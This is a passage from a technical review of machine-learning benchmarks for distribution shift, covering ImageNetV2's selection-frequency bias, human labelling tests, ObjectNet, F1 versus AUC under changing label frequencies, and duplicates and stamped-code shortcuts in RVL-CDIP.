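Another worry is that the method just picks out hard or wrongly labelled images. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that the models misclassified most often, the correlation was close to zero and rarely negative. They conclude that the method is not just picking out difficult images. That is convincing for images that every model gets wrong, but some labelling errors could still produce a negative correlation. If an animal has the wrong label, a good model's correct prediction counts as a mistake, while a poor model's guess sometimes matches the label. Teterwak and colleagues found many wrong labels in Terra Incognita, at least among the photographs that CLIP matched poorly to their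 labels.

Two facts suggest that wrong labels are not the main explanation. First, it is unlikely that more than three quarters of the chest X-rays are mislabelled in this way. Second, vision-language models used without fine-tuning did better on the chosen images when they were more accurate on the ID data, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on the tumour patches. If wrong labels were the reason better models did worse on these images, better vision-language models should have done worse too. The reversal therefore seems related to training on the ID domains. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to shortcuts, since both sets of images may be equally new to them, or equally familiar from pretraining.

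Another useful control would be to run the same search on fresh images from the *training* domains. If it also found large negative subsets there, the new domain could not be the cause, and the subsets would show only that models with higher overall accuracy are not more accurate on every kind of image.

It is also unclear which shortcuts are responsible. Choosing the images that CLIP rated least similar to the training data did not reproduce the effect. On PACS, even the ten most distant images had a correlation of 0.52. The researchers also asked language models to describe what sets the chosen images apart. For Terra Incognita, the answers included "motion blur" and "frost", but the researchers found the descriptions inconsistent. Some shortcuts may have no description that a person would recognise.

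The X-rays come with patient records, which makes the results easier to interpret. Images without any abnormality are about as common in the chosen subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so the falling line is not simply due to a change in how many patients are ill. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices differ significantly between the two sets, as does the share of images with a "Pleural Other" finding, which rises from 61% to 68%. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest around the heart. A hospital that treats many such patients would need to test models on them separately before buying one, because the model with the best average performance may not be the best for these patients.

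## Test sets and metrics that overstate the gap

A benchmark can also overstate the gap, for instance because its new images are harder than the old ones. The best-studied case is ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They had expected similar scores because the source, classes and labelling instructions were the same.

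### Rebuilding a test set

To build a new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, which the original procedure also used, for photographs from a similar period. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The grids also included images from the original test set, so the researchers could measure both under the same conditions. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then drew ten new images, matching the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection from which the original dataset was drawn, and two of the researchers labelled them.

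Chance can't explain the drops, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point. The results are also evidence against overfitting to the old test set, which was a more serious possibility. Researchers had compared models on the same images for almost ten years, and may have kept designs that happened to suit those images. If so, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. Each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues point out that these results don't rule out a form of overfitting that produces the same drop in every model.

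Their own explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of selection frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
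| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. The worst and best convolutional networks in the study differ by about the same amount, excluding AlexNet from 2012 and a few networks of similar accuracy.

Recht and colleagues also show how harder images could produce such regular drops. Suppose the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a model with skill s labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy is then

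Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If only the average difficulty μ rises, every model falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The published scores fit this well. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, a drop of 0.34 on that scale. Subtracting 0.34 from the other models' old probit scores predicts new accuracies of 72.8% for the best model (measured 72.2%), 42.9% for AlexNet (measured 44.0%) and 23.4% for a method that predates deep networks (measured 24.1%). This agreement does not show what makes the images harder, or whether people would find them harder too.

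### Noise in the selection frequencies

Puzzlingly, the first new set had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original, 0.73 compared with 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the way Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image. These estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but their errors still bias the match because ImageNet's images had already been selected for clarity and the Flickr candidates had not.

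An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 90% of people would select a clear image and 50% an unclear one, and that 90% of the images in the old test set are clear but only 10% of the Flickr candidates are. If eight out of ten workers selected an image, the probability that it is clear is 98% if it comes from the old set but only 33% if it comes from Flickr, because unclear candidates are so common there that many reach eight votes by luck. On average, 89% of people would select the old image and 63% the new one, even though both received eight votes.

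Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements, with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had scored slightly higher than the original images in the first study. Both figures are higher than in that study, probably because they accepted only workers with a good record. They also found signs of the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were responsible.

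They then estimated what accuracy would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the new judgements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Judgements from 40 workers still contain some noise, and a standard statistical correction for it reduced the gap to 4.6 points. The final estimate, from a model of the true selection frequencies, is 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

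The remaining gap may be even smaller. Some workers select images more freely than others, which adds noise that the model does not account for. The original images also passed two groups of judges, years apart, while the new ones passed only the second. The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting as the cause of the gap. After it, each point gained on ImageNet corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new set, so newer models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones, though there is still no sign that they lose more.

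### Whether people find the new images harder

Selection frequency measures how crowd workers react to a grid of pictures. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) gave people the same task as the models, which was to assign each image to one of 1,000 classes. Five of the researchers trained for the task, partly by studying dog breeds, then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in random order. Many photographs show several objects, so the scoring accepted any label that reviewers had judged correct. The models included AdvProp and FixRes, two of the strongest networks of the time. FixRes had trained on a billion extra images from Instagram.

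| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

No person's accuracy differed by more than a point between the two sets, while all the models lost 5 to 8 points. A, B and C had reviewed the test images more than six months earlier, but D and E had never seen them and did just as well. With 1,000 images per set, a true drop of two points for any one person could go unnoticed, but not a drop as large as the models'.

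This seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found that people select the new images less often, but the tasks were very different. The trained labellers could consult 100 example photographs of every class and spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, so they may well have identified images that a crowd worker skipped. The new images are harder for the networks and apparently for hurried workers, but barely any harder for careful, trained people. Most of the 11.7 points come from a failure to match the two sets, so they don't show that models fail on equivalent images. The human scores do show, though, that the lost accuracy is attainable.

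Training on the new distribution is one way to separate the difficulty of the test images from the loss caused by the shift. Recht and colleagues trained on part of the new data and found that the lack of such data in training could not explain the size of the drop. This is more consistent with the new images being harder than with their being unfamiliar, although the added images were few compared with the original training set.

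Later networks lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2, especially when any valid label counts as correct. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 networks, including the 100 most accurate on ImageNet. They lost between 6 and 14 points on ImageNetV2 when only the official label counted. When any valid label counted, they lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the usual drop results largely from single-label scoring, because 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels, compared with 16% in the original set.

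That conclusion is too strong. The labels for the two sets come from separate projects, and a team that accepts more labels per image makes its test set easier. Anzaku and colleagues cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues of 30.0% and 34.4%, a far smaller difference. Shankar and colleagues had the same people review the labels for both sets, and models still lost 5 to 8 points when any valid label was accepted. The best recent networks clearly lose less than those of 2019, but the near-zero gaps need confirmation with labels from one team.

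### ObjectNet and the cluttered room

*ObjectNet* produced a much larger drop. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed it so that models could not rely on typical backgrounds and poses. They paid people to photograph objects at home, with randomly assigned object rotations, backgrounds and camera angles. The dataset has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

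ImageNet pictures also usually show one object from close up, while a photograph of a chair in someone's home may include a table, a lamp and a pile of clothes. If the label is "chair", a prediction of "lamp" counts as an error even though the photograph contains a lamp. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran networks on only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole images. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

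This leaves a drop of roughly 25 to 35 points. The remaining drop may be smaller, because Borji could not obtain the original code, and with his own code, using boxes instead of whole images raised scores by 20 to 30 points. But his scores on whole images were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over several altered copies of each image. He calculated that even a gain of 25 points over the best published results would not close the gap. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced a family of larger pretrained networks, also reports a solid improvement on the cropped images.

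Cropping helps to show what went wrong, but it is not quite a fair comparison either, because whoever draws the box shows the network where to look, which ImageNet's test does not do. Borji also found that many ObjectNet pictures are hard even for people. The usual way to measure how much of the remaining drop is due to difficulty is to train a model on similar images, but ObjectNet has no training set and its licence forbids adjusting a model on the test images. Barbu and colleagues tried this themselves and found only small improvements, which they count as a strength of the dataset. The result could also mean that the images are hard for these networks, whatever they have trained on.

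### Benchmarks chosen for their gaps

Even if every gap in a benchmark is accurate, the benchmark as a whole can overstate how much new domains usually reduce performance. WILDS included only datasets with a large gap, which makes sense for comparing remedies, because a remedy can only help where there is a loss to reduce. But Koh and colleagues also describe real shifts that they left out because the losses were small. These include the reviews split by date or product category, and street scenes filmed from cars at other times of day or in other places. A developer who knew only the datasets in WILDS would expect a large loss in these cases too.

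Selecting datasets by their measured gap can also inflate the individual gaps. Suppose many candidate datasets all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. If the designers keep only the datasets with a measured gap above 8 points, the average measured gap in the benchmark will be about 9.6 points. Repeated training runs, such as the ten for the tumour patches, reduce this problem, but they don't remove the effect of choosing a test domain because it is unusual, as the designers did with the fifth hospital.

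### Thresholds when label frequencies change

The choice of metric can make a gap look worse even when the test data are sound. This happens most easily with F1, which combines precision and recall, when a label is common in one domain and rare in another. Let p be the share of positive examples, s the share of positives that the classifier flags and f the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. Then

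F1 = 2ps / (p + ps + (1 − p)f)

A classifier with a true positive rate of s = 0.8 and a false positive rate of f = 0.2 has an F1 of 0.84 when 66% of examples are positive. If only 7% are positive, its F1 falls to 0.36, even though both rates are the same. The AUC does not change, because it depends only on how positives rank against negatives.

Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Fold* how much this matters in practice. Their classifier detects the movements of individual facial muscles, which psychologists number as "action units" (AU). They held out each of five datasets in turn, always with a decision threshold of 0.5. The table shows how common four of the movements are in two of the datasets, and how much the scores changed on average from the training datasets to the held-out one.

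| Movement | Share in BP4D+ | Share in UNBC | Change in F1 | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU6, raised cheeks | 49.8% | 11.5% | −0.172 | −0.028 |
| AU7, tightened eyelids | 66.3% | 7.0% | −0.386 | −0.027 |
| AU10, raised upper lip | 64.8% | 1.1% | −0.472 | −0.071 |
| AU12, raised lip corners | 57.9% | 14.2% | −0.167 | −0.044 |

The detector of tightened eyelids seems to have lost much of its ability on new data when measured by F1, but it still ranks faces almost as well as before, as measured by AUC. F1 is also noisier. When Hinduja and colleagues only reassigned the people in BP4D+ to different folds, the 95% margin averaged 0.065 for F1 and 0.034 for AUC, so a small gap in F1 may be due to the split.

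A better threshold would recover only part of such a loss. In the invented example, if the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold raises F1 from 0.36 to about 0.47, still far below 0.84. The rest of the drop occurs because rarer positives mean more false alarms for each true find. Comparing F1 between domains with very different label frequencies is therefore misleading even after tuning the threshold.

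In other cases the threshold itself is clearly the problem. AU14, which dimples the cheeks, occurs in 52.6% of examples in the GFT dataset, about as often as in BP4D and BP4D+. Flagging every example in GFT would give an F1 of 0.69, but the classifier scored 0.084. At that label frequency, such a low score means the classifier found fewer than one in ten of the dimples. A change in label frequency can't explain the low score, but a lower threshold would at least have found more of the dimples.

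A loss of this kind is exaggerated if the user can correct it. A clinic with some labelled recordings can set its own threshold, and the AUC is then a better guide to how well the model can perform. If the clinic has no labels and has to use the threshold as delivered, it will miss those cases, so the loss is not exaggerated.

Thresholds can also distort comparisons between methods. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) asked language models to estimate how strongly each feature, such as a patient's blood sugar, should affect a prediction. They fitted simple regression models that stay close to these estimates and compared them with ordinary regression models that keep all effects close to zero. The test data came from a different population, such as heart patients in Hungary and Switzerland instead of Cleveland. On two-class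 tasks, using the language models' estimates made the predicted probabilities more accurate but did not improve the ranking of cases. Langseth and colleagues warn that comparing methods by F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 substantially overstates such gains whenever the class balance differs between domains.

### Duplicates in the in-distribution test

An inflated ID score can also make the gap too large. If the ID test set contains copies of training examples, a model can label them from memory. Data from another source contain no such copies, so only the ID score rises. Copies shared between the training data and the *held-out* domain raise the OOD score instead and shrink the gap, as with the duplicate prompts in Fomin's datasets.

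In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, which has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. All the pages come from the archives of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Models that use only the image of the page lose 14 to 28 points on documents from other sources, while text models lose 3 or 4.

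The share of duplicates sets a limit on how much of this loss they can explain. DiT-large, an image model, has a published accuracy of 92.7%. If it labelled every duplicated page correctly, its accuracy on the remaining 64.8% of pages would have to be

(92.7 − 35.2) / 0.648 = 88.7%

Removing the duplicated pages from the test set would therefore lower its score by at most 4 points. If an image model loses 14 points or more elsewhere, most of that gap must have another cause.

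One likely cause is that models use a shortcut, the identification codes that lawyers stamped on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only features of these codes was right 69% of the time, and one of the best models lost 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. Like duplicates, the codes raise the in-distribution score and do not help elsewhere. The difference is that a model's reliance on the codes is a real weakness, which a test on other documents should expose.

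Wrong labels may also widen the gap. Larson and Leach judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong, yet the highest published accuracy is 98.8%. If the test set has the same error rate, that model must agree with the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the pages. It presumably learned the labellers' mistakes from the training set, and would be marked wrong for repeating them on correctly labelled documents from elsewhere.

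Cleaning a benchmark does not necessarily shrink its gap, however. When Larson and Leach corrected all the defects together and retrained 13 models, the models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original data. Removing duplicates and codes makes the test harder, but consistent labels evidently raised scores by more than the removals lowered them. If accuracy on outside documents stayed the same, the cleaning would slightly widen the gap.
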